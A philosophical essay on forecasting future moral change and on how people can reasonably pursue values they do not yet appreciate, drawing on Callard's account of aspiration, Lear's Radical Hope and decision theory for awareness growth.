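Some critics might say that nobody can imagine values very different from their own. Danaher replies that historians do something similar when they work out what it was like to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. This is encouraging, but those historians can read books by people who believed it. Someone imagining future values has no such books, and must invent the values as well as work out what it would be like to hold them.

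To find out what drives changes in values, he recommends comparing cultures, running psychological experiments and studying history. One of his models is the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a society's values depend on how it obtains energy. On this account, foragers share food and tolerate little inequality because their supplies are precarious. Farming societies before mechanisation came to justify slavery and rank because they depended on heavy manual labour, and societies that burn fossil fuels favour political and gender equality more. If Morris is right, a forecaster who expects a new source of energy has some reason to expect new attitudes to hierarchy, even without knowing what they will be.

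Danaher offers a map of his own, a triangle whose corners represent societies that prioritise the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines. Each corner has values that support its kind of intelligence, and real societies lie somewhere between the corners. He calls the map informed speculation.

A map of possible values can include only those its maker can already name. Danaher narrows the possibilities partly by listing goods that existing theories recognise, such as pleasure, desire satisfaction, knowledge, friendship, beauty, education, health, money, family and food. People could rank these ten goods in more than 3.6 million orders, but reordering them can't add a value that is missing. Jeroen Hopster (2022) points out in *Future value change* that the list doesn't obviously contain sustainability, which people began to articulate clearly only in the last decades of the twentieth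 century.

Hopster suggests studying how practices gain and lose moral significance. Birth outside marriage was a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century, but now hardly matters morally there. He thinks that moral norms often develop in response to problems of living together, so a forecaster should ask which problems societies will face next and what pressure these will put on their values. Someone in 1900 who foresaw a crowded planet with polluted air and shrinking forests could have expected a new value something like sustainability to emerge, even without having the word.

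He also wants to limit forecasts to realistic possibilities. These should be consistent with what we know and have positive support, such as a historical precedent or a mechanism that could bring them about. This sensibly excludes Danaher's example of a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. But it would also exclude any radically new value whose causes we don't yet understand, and some of the most important changes may involve such values. A forecaster can reduce this loss by allowing for values not yet identified, but that adds nothing to what Williams said.

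Yang (2024) hopes that computers can learn how moral progress works from historical texts. The project, *ProgressGym*, uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models, and one of its challenges is to anticipate moral progress. The aim is to stop AI systems from reinforcing the mistaken moral beliefs of their own time. The obvious check, comparing forecasts with what people later wrote, would test only whether a forecaster can predict how opinion changes, as Strimling's model does. A forecaster that passed might predict a change for the worse equally well.

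### Responding to a revolution in advance

Suppose a woman who eats pork expects that people in 2100 will condemn pig farming. She still has to decide what, if anything, this should mean for her now. Danaher and Hopster, in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022), identify eight ways to answer this question, without endorsing any of them. Some concern what she should do and others what she should believe. They depend heavily on how certain she is of her prediction, and also on her views about ethics and about what morality is.

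She might not change her behaviour. If she thinks that right and wrong are whatever her own society accepts, she will see no reason to defer to the moral opinions of people in 2100. Or she might become less confident that eating pork is permissible and go on eating it anyway. This second reaction is hard to defend if the possible wrong is serious and giving up pork would be a small sacrifice.

Someone who is confident that people will come to condemn pig farming, and that this will correct a mistake, has a good reason to join them early. Danaher notes that some American judges have reached decisions partly because they wanted to be on the right side of history. But predicting that people will condemn pig farming does not show that they will be right to. Someone who expected the change but thought it a mistake could use the same prediction to organise resistance.

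She might also want to influence what future people believe. Rini (2015) warns that those who benefit from existing power structures would probably control the technology for doing this, and might use it to make later generations less willing to question oppressive norms. Future people might also resent finding their ancestors' "thumbprint on their moral scale". Yet parents and teachers can't avoid influencing the next generation. In a 2026 talk for MoPIC, a lecture series on moral progress, Frauke Albersmeier argued that educators who want moral progress must actively wish for their pupils to become better people than they are themselves. Educators find this difficult, particularly over the treatment of animals, because their pupils' progress would expose their own failings. A teacher who managed it would be preparing for moral progress without having to know what it will consist of.

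Williams gives the most detailed advice for someone who expects that we are wrong about something but doesn't know what. He considers guarding against each possible wrong separately, as someone does by giving up meat in case animals matter. This works in some cases, but a country can go wrong by fighting too many wars or too few, and money spent on conservation can't also feed the hungry. We also can't guard against a specific wrong that nobody has thought of. Doing as little as possible is no safer, because we may be failing in duties to help, and our children would learn nothing from our caution.

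He therefore recommends preparing for moral catastrophes in general. Whatever the wrong turns out to be, people will have to recognise it and then stop it, and they can act now to make both easier. To recognise it, they may need science as much as philosophy. For example, a philosopher might know that we should protect conscious beings, a biologist might know that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer might know how to make nets that spare them. This knowledge won't help until they share it with one another and somebody persuades the fishermen or the legislature.

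A society needs savings and changeable laws to stop a wrong quickly. Williams objects to towns where people can get around only by car, because residents would have to rebuild almost everything if they found they ought to give up private cars. He also cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent secession. It would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but the states did not ratify it. He would like legislatures to pass more laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

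But laws that are easy to change are also easy to make worse. The Constitution's rigidity would have protected slavery if the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment, but since 1865 it has protected the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. A society that expected its values to drift might reasonably want some laws to be hard to repeal. Williams's advice works best where people are more likely to correct mistakes than to make new ones, and his own argument gives them some reason to doubt that they are.

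The advice could also require great sacrifices. Williams thinks that ending an unrecognised catastrophe would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. To speed up progress, he would consider more austere lives, less privacy, schools that concentrate on the most talented children, and a medical system that puts keeping people productive ahead of relieving the suffering of the elderly and dying. He admits that such measures might themselves turn out to need reversing. The medical policy would worsen the treatment of old people, which Appiah had already listed among the things our descendants will condemn.

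An unspecified wrong can seem to outweigh any sacrifice we can name. It would be safer to begin with measures that are worth taking even if no moral catastrophe exists, such as supporting research, protecting people who complain and keeping public debts manageable. Before making more drastic sacrifices, we would need evidence that they would help us find the wrong sooner, and Williams leaves it to others to work out what speeds up moral progress.

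### Foreseeing new goods

Most of these methods are better at finding wrongs than at finding new goods. A wrong usually has victims, and some of them may already be protesting. Critics can also often show that a practice conflicts with principles its defenders accept. By contrast, nobody in 1850 protested about the lack of cinema, and no accepted principle implied that it should exist. Hopster makes the imbalance worse by advising people who study future values for practical purposes to focus on realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful. That makes sense for avoiding disasters, but it gives them little reason to look for new goods.

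Still, Williams's inductive argument has a more cheerful counterpart. Nearly every past society lacked things that later people came to love, including novels, string quartets, mountaineering and football leagues. Our own society probably lacks such things too. The argument works as long as some of the things people came to love are really worth having, even if their admirers disagree about which is best.

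People can also partly predict where new goods will appear. An observant Londoner in 1850, who knew about photographs, magic lanterns and the popularity of melodrama, might have guessed that people would find a way to make pictures move and use them to tell stories. He would have found it much harder to foresee what directors could do by cutting from a man's face to a bowl of soup, because film-makers discovered this by joining pieces of film and watching the result. His guess would have given him a reason to expect a new art, but very little idea of whether he would like it.

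## Reasons to pursue a value one does not yet appreciate

A man who finds raga dull can take lessons in it, whereas a Londoner in 1850 could do nothing to learn to appreciate cinema. Suppose the man struggles to stay awake during his listening homework. He can't say he takes the class because he loves the music. If he only wanted to please a friend, it would make sense to give up when the friend moved away, and if he only wanted to seem cultured, he could memorise a few clever remarks and skip the concerts. He wants to appreciate raga for what is good in it, though he doesn't yet know what that is.

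Someone trying to learn to value a kind of music faces a dilemma. If he already values the music, he has nothing to acquire. If he doesn't, its value apparently can't motivate him, so he must be making the effort for some other reason.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made the dilemma harder to escape. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motives she already has. This view is called internalism about reasons. Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits as motives, along with desires. Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in his glass, even if he believes it is gin. Deliberation can also include imagining what something would be like, which may give him a new desire.

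Bernard Williams discusses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, the family are wrong if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from his own motives to enlisting, though they can still call him ungrateful.

This verdict is attractive in Owen's case but awkward for the man in the raga class. His friendship and his wish to seem cultured both give him reasons to attend. But he can't hear the music's structure, so he can't grasp its value through imagination, and internalism seems to leave him with only the wrong reasons.

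### A reason with two faces

Agnes Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that people can have a distinct kind of reason, a proleptic reason, to pursue a value they grasp only in part and expect to grasp better. She calls this kind of pursuit aspiration.

Valuing something is different from believing that it is valuable. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, follows Samuel Scheffler in holding that people who value a thing believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving them reasons to act, and regard these responses as justified. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and people who know her would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear some. Similarly, the man can believe that raga is good before he comes to value it, though it is still unclear how a value he doesn't feel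 can motivate him.

Callard's main example in her book *Aspiration* (2018) is a student in a music appreciation class. Paul Katsafanas, in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019), calls her Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade, but Brad doesn't care whether he comes to understand music. Jane may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse a shortcut that earned her the grade without bringing her closer to loving music.

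Jane can't truthfully say that she is listening because music is valuable in itself, since she doesn't yet love it that way. If she mentioned only the grade, she would be describing Brad's reason rather than her own. Callard doesn't think we can add the two reasons together either, because someone who had both in full would already love music, and it would be strange for them to take a class in music appreciation. She concludes that Jane has a single reason with two faces. The "proximate" face is whatever appeals to Jane now, such as the grade, and the "distal" face is the value of music as Jane will see it if she succeeds.

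The two faces are connected because Jane judges her present motives by the value she is trying to reach. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says that an aspirant is embarrassed that grades matter to her and is trying to become someone who doesn't need them; Brad has no such embarrassment.

### Ambition and self-manipulation

An ambitious person, by contrast, already knows what would be good about succeeding. Someone who wants to make a million dollars may have to change his job and his habits, but if he gets the money, he will value it much as he did at the start. Ambition can turn into aspiration. Callard tells Marshall that a person may enter a career thinking he knows what he will get out of it, then find he has a great deal to learn about the life it involves.

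People also change their tastes to serve values they already have, which Callard calls self-cultivation. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she decided that a good guest would not keep refusing their meat dishes, so she gave up vegetarianism and tried to learn to enjoy meat. She knew what to change and why because she already valued hospitality. She had no such prior commitment to guide her when she set out to become a classicist. As a student she could have said only that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. She began to see what was good about classics only while doing this work, and her career in it was brief.

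Jane's chocolate looks more like self-manipulation, but it just keeps her in her chair, and she still has to do the listening. Callard describes aspiration as a kind of learning, and Jane wants to learn to hear what is good in the music. A hypnotist might do as well as a teacher if she only wanted to like music, but a liking that a hypnotist installed would not help her hear what is good in it.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is learning to value something or pretending to. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, imagines trying to like yoga. After a few weeks she might not know whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself that she does, and her friends might suspect that she only likes the idea of being a healthy person. Callard thinks outsiders can sometimes tell. In a passage from her book quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she says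 that people who know the aspirant and have the relevant expertise can look at the aspirant's work so far and tell her to try harder or give up. This is useful when such people exist, though a music teacher who is paid for lessons may not be impartial about whether a pupil should continue.

### The authority of the later self

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) restates the dilemma in terms she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't, the change isn't her own doing.

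Someone who does not yet appreciate a value can't solve that problem by approving of it in advance. Suppose a woman has three values and wants to know whether she should keep the first. If she uses it in her assessment, she will be biased in its favour. She could ask whether someone with only the other two should adopt it, but she is not that person, so the answer doesn't settle what she should do. She could also ask whether all her values fit together and conclude that she ought to care about politics, but she could reach that conclusion and still not care.

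Callard's solution is that, in aspiration, a person's later self sets the standard and her present self tries to understand that later self. We usually suppose instead that the present self decides what the later self should be like. Callard's view doesn't require the future to cause the past. Jane's present desires cause her to go to class, but whether those desires are the right ones depends on the values of the person she is trying to become.

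However, a person has many possible later selves, including the egoist whom the altruist's novel would produce. If being a later self were enough for authority, all of them would have it. Callard avoids this by limiting aspiration to things that really are valuable. She tells Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because "you cannot learn what is not the case".

On Callard's view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, because being a gangster has no distinctive value for him to discover. Thomason worries that this idea of value is too moralised. For example, Lemmy Kilmister wanted Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. The band could work hard at this and get better at it, and there may be something good in it that is hard to describe in respectable terms.

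The restriction also doesn't help anyone who is halfway through a change. If egoism is a mistake, the altruist wasn't aspiring when she read the novel, but she could discover this only by finding out whether it is. Callard describes what it is to succeed in learning a value, but a person could fail without noticing any difference from success.

### Whether internalism has to change

An internalist can reply that Jane's desire to love music is itself one of her present motives. She can reason from it to taking a class, just as she might reason from thirst to drinking a glass of water. On David Lewis's account, to value something is to desire to desire it, so Jane has already begun to value music.

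Callard rejects a very general version of this reply. L. A. Paul suggests that someone might rationally make a choice that would transform her preferences because she wants to have new ones. Callard objects that this reason would support emigrating just as well as having a child. But Jane specifically wants to love music, so the objection doesn't apply to her.

For wishes like Jane's, Callard has a different argument, which Ben Wolfson (2024) discusses in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*. Satisfied Sue and Aspiring Anne enjoy music equally, but only Anne wants to enjoy it more, so only Anne has a reason to take the class. This reason can't come from Anne's desire for music, because Sue has the same desire. Callard accepts that Anne also has a desire about her desires, but says this second desire rests on the value of music, which Anne is badly placed to appreciate.

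Callard tells Marshall that internalists make the same mistake as people who think a moving arrow is just an arrow in a series of positions. Internalists list what a person wants at a given time and leave out that she is changing. On this account, Anne's dissatisfaction is "an attempt to acquire a desire" rather than one more desire on the list. To account for her case, internalists would have to let some reasons depend on motives that a person is still working towards. Callard accepts that this gives up their central claim, and concludes that proleptic reasons are not internal.

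The comparison with the arrow is less damaging to internalism than it looks. A physicist describing an arrow at an instant can give its velocity as well as its position. An internalist can likewise include Anne's dissatisfaction among the present facts about her. The dissatisfaction affects what Anne does, and Sue doesn't have it, which seems to be all the internalist needs.

### Curiosity and ordinary desire

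Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values, but thinks ordinary reasons can explain how. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He set out to enjoy running itself and eventually did. Running became less painful, and he began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as the feeling of controlling his fatigue. At each stage he had enough reason to run, though his reasons changed as he did. Callard may be right that a desire alone can't explain why someone tries to deepen it, but people rarely act on a single desire.

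He also denies that combined reasons need a special theory. A good tennis player may want an opponent who could beat her, and also want to win. She could make the game difficult by tying her shoelaces together, or make winning easy by playing against children, but neither would give her what she wants. Her two aims modify each other, but this doesn't make her reason mysterious.

It is not unusual to act without fully understanding one's goal. A man arguing with a friend may know that he is arguing about who was at fault but not that he is jealous. If asked why she is taking the music class, Jane can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she is trying to find out why. Katsafanas thinks this is a perfectly good answer.

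Callard had anticipated critics who would explain her examples by the aspirant's weak early appreciation of the value she pursues. She replied that this appreciation supports the aspirant only as the mud of a swamp supports someone standing in it. She also argued from university teaching. If students already knew what they wanted from their education, they would be like car shoppers, and teachers would simply supply what they wanted. If students had no grasp of its value, teachers would have to decide everything for them, as they do for small children. Neither description fits a student who wants to find out for herself what is worth learning.

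This account of good students is convincing, but it doesn't refute Katsafanas, who can reply that the students are curious and trust their teachers. Curious people can direct their own inquiries without knowing what they will discover.

Wolfson objects more fundamentally that Callard's aspirants hardly seem to want the things they pursue. Callard's music student respects music, feels guilty about not enjoying it, and has to bribe herself to listen. Wolfson describes such a person in two other ways. In the first, she has been moved by a performance, or has read a critic who heard more in it than she did, and is curious to hear more herself. She knows only part of what is good about music, but that is enough to attract her. In the second, she has no interest in music and takes the class out of vanity, because she is ashamed of lacking a taste she thinks she ought to have. Neither description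 needs a proleptic reason to explain why she pursues music.

Wolfson thinks Callard loses sight of partial understanding, which is supposed to be her subject. Callard gives the student in her example one reason the student fully grasps, the grade, and another she will grasp only in the future. Wolfson reads these as simply a reason the student has and a reason she doesn't have. Someone learning to ski, by contrast, already gets some of the pleasure of skiing, and that pleasure draws her back to the slope. Callard also counts making friends as aspiration, but people who are becoming friends don't usually have to hide boredom with each other.

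The second half of this criticism is a little unfair. Callard tells Marshall that an aspirant must already have some desire that points roughly towards the new one, and that the new desire may turn out to be the fullest expression of the old. Once she grants this, though, her aspirant is close to Wolfson's first student. She can still insist that some learners have very little pleasure to go on, and the man in the raga class is one of them. His friend's testimony and his experience of agreeing with the friend about other music give him a reason to investigate that Bernard Williams could accept.

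Callard's account is more helpful on what counts as success. If the man were only curious whether he would like raga, twenty dull concerts would answer his question. An aspirant would treat the same result as a failure, and might suspect that he had listened badly. He can't use his present tastes to decide which response is right, since they are what he is trying to improve. But in many inquiries, people can't say in advance what the right answer is. A man trying to remember a name, for example, may reject several wrong ones before he gets it. His present motives can give him a reason to search even though they don't determine the right answer.

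### Hope without a teacher

Katsafanas points out that Callard's aspirants all have models to follow. None of them tries to appreciate something that nobody else values. Someone who did would have no testimony to trust and nobody to imitate, so the critics' explanations would be much harder to apply.

The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a case of this kind in *Radical Hope* (2006). Plenty Coups, born in 1848, was the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains. In old age he told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer, but he would say little about the years after the buffalo disappeared, except that "after this nothing happened."

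In fact a great deal had happened to him, including moving to a reservation, taking up farming and travelling to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear asks what he could have meant if we take him at his word. Crow life had been organised around hunting and war. A warrior won honour by counting coups, for example by touching an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. If he planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle, he was declaring that he would not retreat from it. Once the United States had put an end to fighting between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could no longer make that declaration by doing so.

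Even cooking a meal had helped prepare people to hunt or fight. Lear suggests that nothing happened because, by Crow standards, nothing counted as living well or badly any more. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

When Plenty Coups was about nine, he dreamed that the buffalo vanished and strange spotted animals took their place. In the dream, a storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird known for listening to others and learning from their mistakes. The elders concluded that white people would take over the country, and that the Crow might keep their land if they learned to listen like the chickadee. They now had a policy, but they still didn't know what a good life without buffalo would be like.

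Lear calls the Crow's hope radical because it was for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". He reconstructs Plenty Coups's reasoning roughly as follows. The Crow are going to lose the only way of living well that they know. But God is good, and the goodness of the world goes beyond what the Crow can understand. So they may hope that something good will come, even though they can't yet conceive of it.

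Lear thinks that people without this faith can reason similarly. Human understanding is limited, so it would be surprising if our present concepts covered every good thing. That is plausible, but, as with Bostrom's posthuman goods, the possibility of an unknown good does not give us reason to expect one.

### Hope and wishful thinking

Lear therefore needs to distinguish radical hope from wishful thinking. Following Freud, he describes wishful thinkers as people who expect the world to change to suit them without taking realistic steps to change it. He also asks whether Plenty Coups's hope was courageous, using five conditions drawn from Aristotle. Courageous people have a sound sense of what is shameful and frightening, aim at something fine, judge their situation well, accept serious risks, and do not act boldly only out of optimism.

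Plenty Coups meets several of these conditions easily. He accepted that the buffalo were going, and he worked for what might come afterwards by allying with the United States, negotiating over land and urging young people to go to school. Lear contrasts him with the Lakota leader Sitting Bull and the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that spread across the Plains around 1890. Many dancers expected the dead and the buffalo to return and white people to disappear. Lear thinks they used a vision to avoid reality, whereas Plenty Coups used one to face it.

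The contrast between radical hope and the Ghost Dance is less clear than Lear makes it. Wovoka, the Paiute prophet whose visions began the Ghost Dance, also told his followers to keep the peace and to work for white people, which were realistic steps. The dancers who expected the buffalo to return knew exactly what they were hoping for, and their hope failed because it included a false prediction. Radical hope includes no comparable prediction, so events can hardly refute it. This protects the person who has it from disappointment, but it is no evidence that the hope is reasonable.

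The condition about aiming at something fine is also hard to apply, because the Crow understanding of what was fine had depended on the life they were losing. Lear answers that they could keep a thinner idea of courage, which no longer required coup-sticks and meant facing serious risks well for the sake of something worthwhile. But people can't use that idea to work out which new pursuits are worthwhile. In practice Plenty Coups had more to guide him, since he wanted the Crow to survive as a people, keep their land and go on learning from others. These aims help explain what he did, but the more weight we give them, the less his hope resembles hope for something wholly beyond his concepts.

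Ordinary prudence also explains some of it. The Crow were a small nation under pressure from the more numerous Sioux, and had good reasons for the alliance whatever the future held. They did keep part of their land, though the United States took most of it. This does not prove that Plenty Coups was right to hope, because whether a hope is sensible does not depend on how it turns out. To be of use to people facing such a loss, Lear's conditions have to apply before anyone knows the result.

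His conditions are most useful for assessing how people hope. Meeting them can show that someone has faced the facts and is doing useful work, but not that any good is coming. A practical argument can fill part of this gap. If the Crow had been certain that nothing worthwhile could follow, few would have done the work that a new way of life required. They had a reason to keep the possibility open as long as the work didn't demand too much of them. Schooling and farming also had some value even if no new way of life emerged. The argument doesn't depend on believing that success is likely, but it is weaker when the hope requires terrible sacrifices.

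The Crow had given up their Sun Dance by about 1875. It had been a prayer for revenge against an enemy, and it lost its purpose when the Crow could no longer go to war. In 1941, nine years after Plenty Coups died, they learned a different Sun Dance from the Shoshone, an old enemy, and danced it to pray for the sick and for men away at war.

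## Decision theory for values not yet discovered

To judge how much to sacrifice for a new way of life, the Crow would have had to compare their losses with a good that nobody could describe. Decision theory is the standard tool for comparing uncertain prospects. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a probability and a utility, a number that represents how much she values it. She then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The method works only if she can list the outcomes and assign these numbers.

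### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't rationally assign utilities to the outcomes of some of their most important choices. Many people decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul thinks this isn't a rational way to choose, whether they decide to have a child or remain childless. Until they have a child of their own, they don't know what the experience is like, so they have no sound basis for giving it a utility. Parenthood may also change what they care about. Even if they could predict how satisfied they would be as parents, they would still have to decide whether to judge the outcome by their present preferences or their later ones.

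In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) makes the same point with vampires. You have a single chance to become one, of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you that it is the best thing ever. Their agreement doesn't settle the matter, as agreement among so many people you trust normally would, because they are judging as vampires. You don't know whether becoming vampires showed them something good or just changed what they like.

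Some philosophers think standard decision theory can already handle such cases. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming experience from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing. Paul's examples belong to the first group, and Chang argues that they raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson think decision theory needs an extension. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson 2022) treats Paul's cases as examples of awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility or distinction that was missing from one's picture of a decision. A prospective parent doesn't know which outcome will occur and can't list all the outcomes that might. If decision theory can guide people who expect their list to grow, it may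 be able to guide her.

People make such choices in ordinary life. Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of going to a film festival partly in the hope of discovering a genre you have never heard of. You can't say what the genre will be like, but you can compare going to the festival with staying at home. Paul accepts that people can value discovery for its own sake, but thinks they have no other basis for choosing. Steele and Stefánsson disagree, since a festival-goer can also consider what she has enjoyed before and what festivals usually offer.

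The festival is a much easier case than parenthood, because you have probably been to something similar and you can walk out of a bad film. But it shows that someone can rationally compare two options without being able to describe everything one of them might bring.

### How a list of possibilities grows

One of Steele and Stefánsson's main examples comes from Australia in the 1920s, where conservationists wanted to get rid of an invasive cactus called prickly pear. They could go on digging it up by hand, or release a moth that might eat it. A conservationist who considered only whether the moth would eat the cactus would have overlooked the possibility that it would eat native plants instead. The moth destroyed the cactus, but some other animals that Australians introduced to control pests did a lot of damage.

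A person's list of possibilities can grow in two ways. Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat, and has considered only whether her landlord will raise the rent. She then realises that he might sell, in which case she couldn't rent the flat at any price. This is growth by expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with every possibility already on her list. Next she realises that interest rates might rise, which would affect her mortgage if she bought. This is growth by refinement, because it divides possibilities already on her list into finer ones.

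Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. Their theory therefore covers both the tenant, who knows that landlords sell flats, and the early industrialists, who had no idea that burning coal could warm the planet. It doesn't cover every kind of unrecognised value, though, because Steele and Stefánsson take a person's basic values as given and ask what she may have missed about the world. It is unclear how their theory would represent someone who came to want something that none of her earlier aims had prepared her for.

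### Keeping the old ratios

When the tenant's list grows, she has to revise her probabilities. Standard Bayesian theory explains how to revise them when she learns that a possibility on the list is true or false, but it has no rule for adding a new one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities she had already considered, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after her awareness grows, then P(A)/P(B) should equal P⁺(A)/P⁺(B). If she thought noisy neighbours twice as likely as quiet ones, she should still think so after realising that her landlord might sell.

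This is sensible for the neighbours, but Steele and Stefánsson show that it can't be a general rule. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair, which you think is twice as likely as their being just good friends. Then someone reminds you that your birthday is coming up and suggests that the two of them are planning a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. Friendship now seems much more likely than an affair. It is rational for the ratio to change here, because the new possibility is evidence about the old ones.

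Defenders of the rule could reply that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so you never compared the same two possibilities twice. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc. The reply would also make the rule useless to anyone who wants to know how worried to be.

Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) gives a more precise account of when the ratios have to stay the same. A patient has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor calls to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no probability for them. Piermont suggests that he first divide C's probability between them and then remove C2 in the usual way. If he divides it equally, he gets 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because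 the news didn't count against any part of either.

But some news cuts across every category a person had. Piermont compares this to a paradigm shift and shows that his rule then puts almost no limit on how her beliefs may change. Something similar seems true of values. A woman who discovers that she likes one more kind of music will probably still prefer swimming to chess. If she undergoes a religious conversion, she may have to reconsider swimming, chess and everything else, and her earlier preferences will be little help in predicting the result.

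People also need to be careful when somebody else chooses what to bring to their attention. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this as a possible objection to reverse Bayesianism in strategic settings, though the objection doesn't apply to the problem the paper studies. For example, an estate agent might tell a tenant that her landlord could sell, but not that interest rates could rise. She should ask why he mentioned only the first possibility, and his motives may be a reason to change her other probabilities too.

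### Making room for the unknown

A person who expects her list to grow can add a catch-all, an extra entry for whatever she has left out. In the broadest version, it stands for every possibility she hasn't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson credit the philosopher Alan Hájek with a way of stating the difficulty with this version. To understand "everything else", she would have to subtract the possibilities she knows about from the full set, and she has no grasp of the full set.

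They therefore prefer a more modest catch-all, which stands for the kinds of thing she suspects she may have missed and might later be able to describe. People use similar entries all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual incident on the road" without distinguishing between a collision and an attack by magpies. Unlike the cyclist, who could give more detail but doesn't need to, the person with a catch-all can't give the detail she would like to.

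Steele and Stefánsson's most serious example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the necessary scale, and even its supporters admit they don't know most of its side effects. Suppose a policy-maker gives 90% probability to outcomes she can describe, and thinks spraying would on average be 10 units better than not spraying in those cases. She gives the remaining 10% to the catch-all. If she still decides against spraying, and is consistent, she must think spraying would be more than 90 units worse if the catch-all came true, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90.

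So she can be cautious about unknown side effects and still maximise expected utility. But this calculation works backwards from her decision to the utility she must have given the catch-all, so it doesn't help her choose that utility.

### Trusting a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson's principle of Awareness Reflection offers her some help with the probabilities. It applies when a person expects her awareness to grow between now and some later time, and expects nothing else to happen to her. Her present probability for any claim should then equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each. She should trust her later self because that self will be just as rational and well informed as she is now, and will have thought of more possibilities.

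Their example is a choice between going to the beach and staying at home to watch television. You give sun a probability of 0.4 and cloud 0.4, and leave 0.2 for some kind of weather you haven't thought of, which happens to be mist. You might expect all your probabilities to stay the same when you think of it. Or you might think it equally likely that you will end up with 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud, or with 0.2 for sun and 0.6 for cloud. In that case the average for each is still 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because sun and cloud now seem equally likely to you, and one will come to seem three times as likely as the other.

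People who violate Awareness Reflection can lose money for certain. Suppose you now give sun a probability of 0.4 but know that you will give it 0.3 once you have thought of mist. A bookmaker could sell you a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if it is sunny. After you had thought of mist, he could buy it back for 30p, which you would then consider fair. You would have lost 10p whatever the weather. Steele and Stefánsson give a more complicated set of bets that works even if you aren't certain what your later probability will be.

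The argument has gaps, some of which they acknowledge. A person may have no idea what probabilities she will have later, which leaves her no average to match. She may also expect changes other than a growth in awareness. For example, a hallucinogenic drug could give her new ideas but also damage her judgement, so she would have no reason to adopt its effects in advance. The philosopher R. A. Briggs had already argued for a similar restriction on the older reflection principles, which deal with ordinary learning.

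Steele and Stefánsson also defend a version for preferences. If you expect to prefer staying at home once you are more aware, and nothing else about you will change, you shouldn't prefer the beach now. If you did, you would be willing to pay to prevent yourself from acting on better knowledge. They contrast this with a man who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers, because he expects to want another child once he has forgotten those nights. He too is restricting his later choices, but he has reason to trust his present self more than his later self.

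Brian Hedden objects to a more general principle of this kind because what people prefer often depends on what they have already chosen, as with Parfit's teenage mother. Steele and Stefánsson reply that their own principle doesn't apply if you make a choice in the meantime, because more has then happened than a growth in awareness. This avoids the objection but excludes most of Paul's cases. People find out what it is like to be a parent, for example, by becoming one. The preference principle could require a woman to respect the preferences she would have after a long talk with her sister about motherhood, but not those she would have as a mother.

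### Refining before choosing

People can look for new possibilities as well as prepare for them. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected utility, which suggests that looking is worthwhile when it is free. Suppose you can check a weather forecast before deciding whether to go to the beach. You lose nothing if the forecast doesn't change your mind, and it will change your mind only if you then expect to be better off doing something else.

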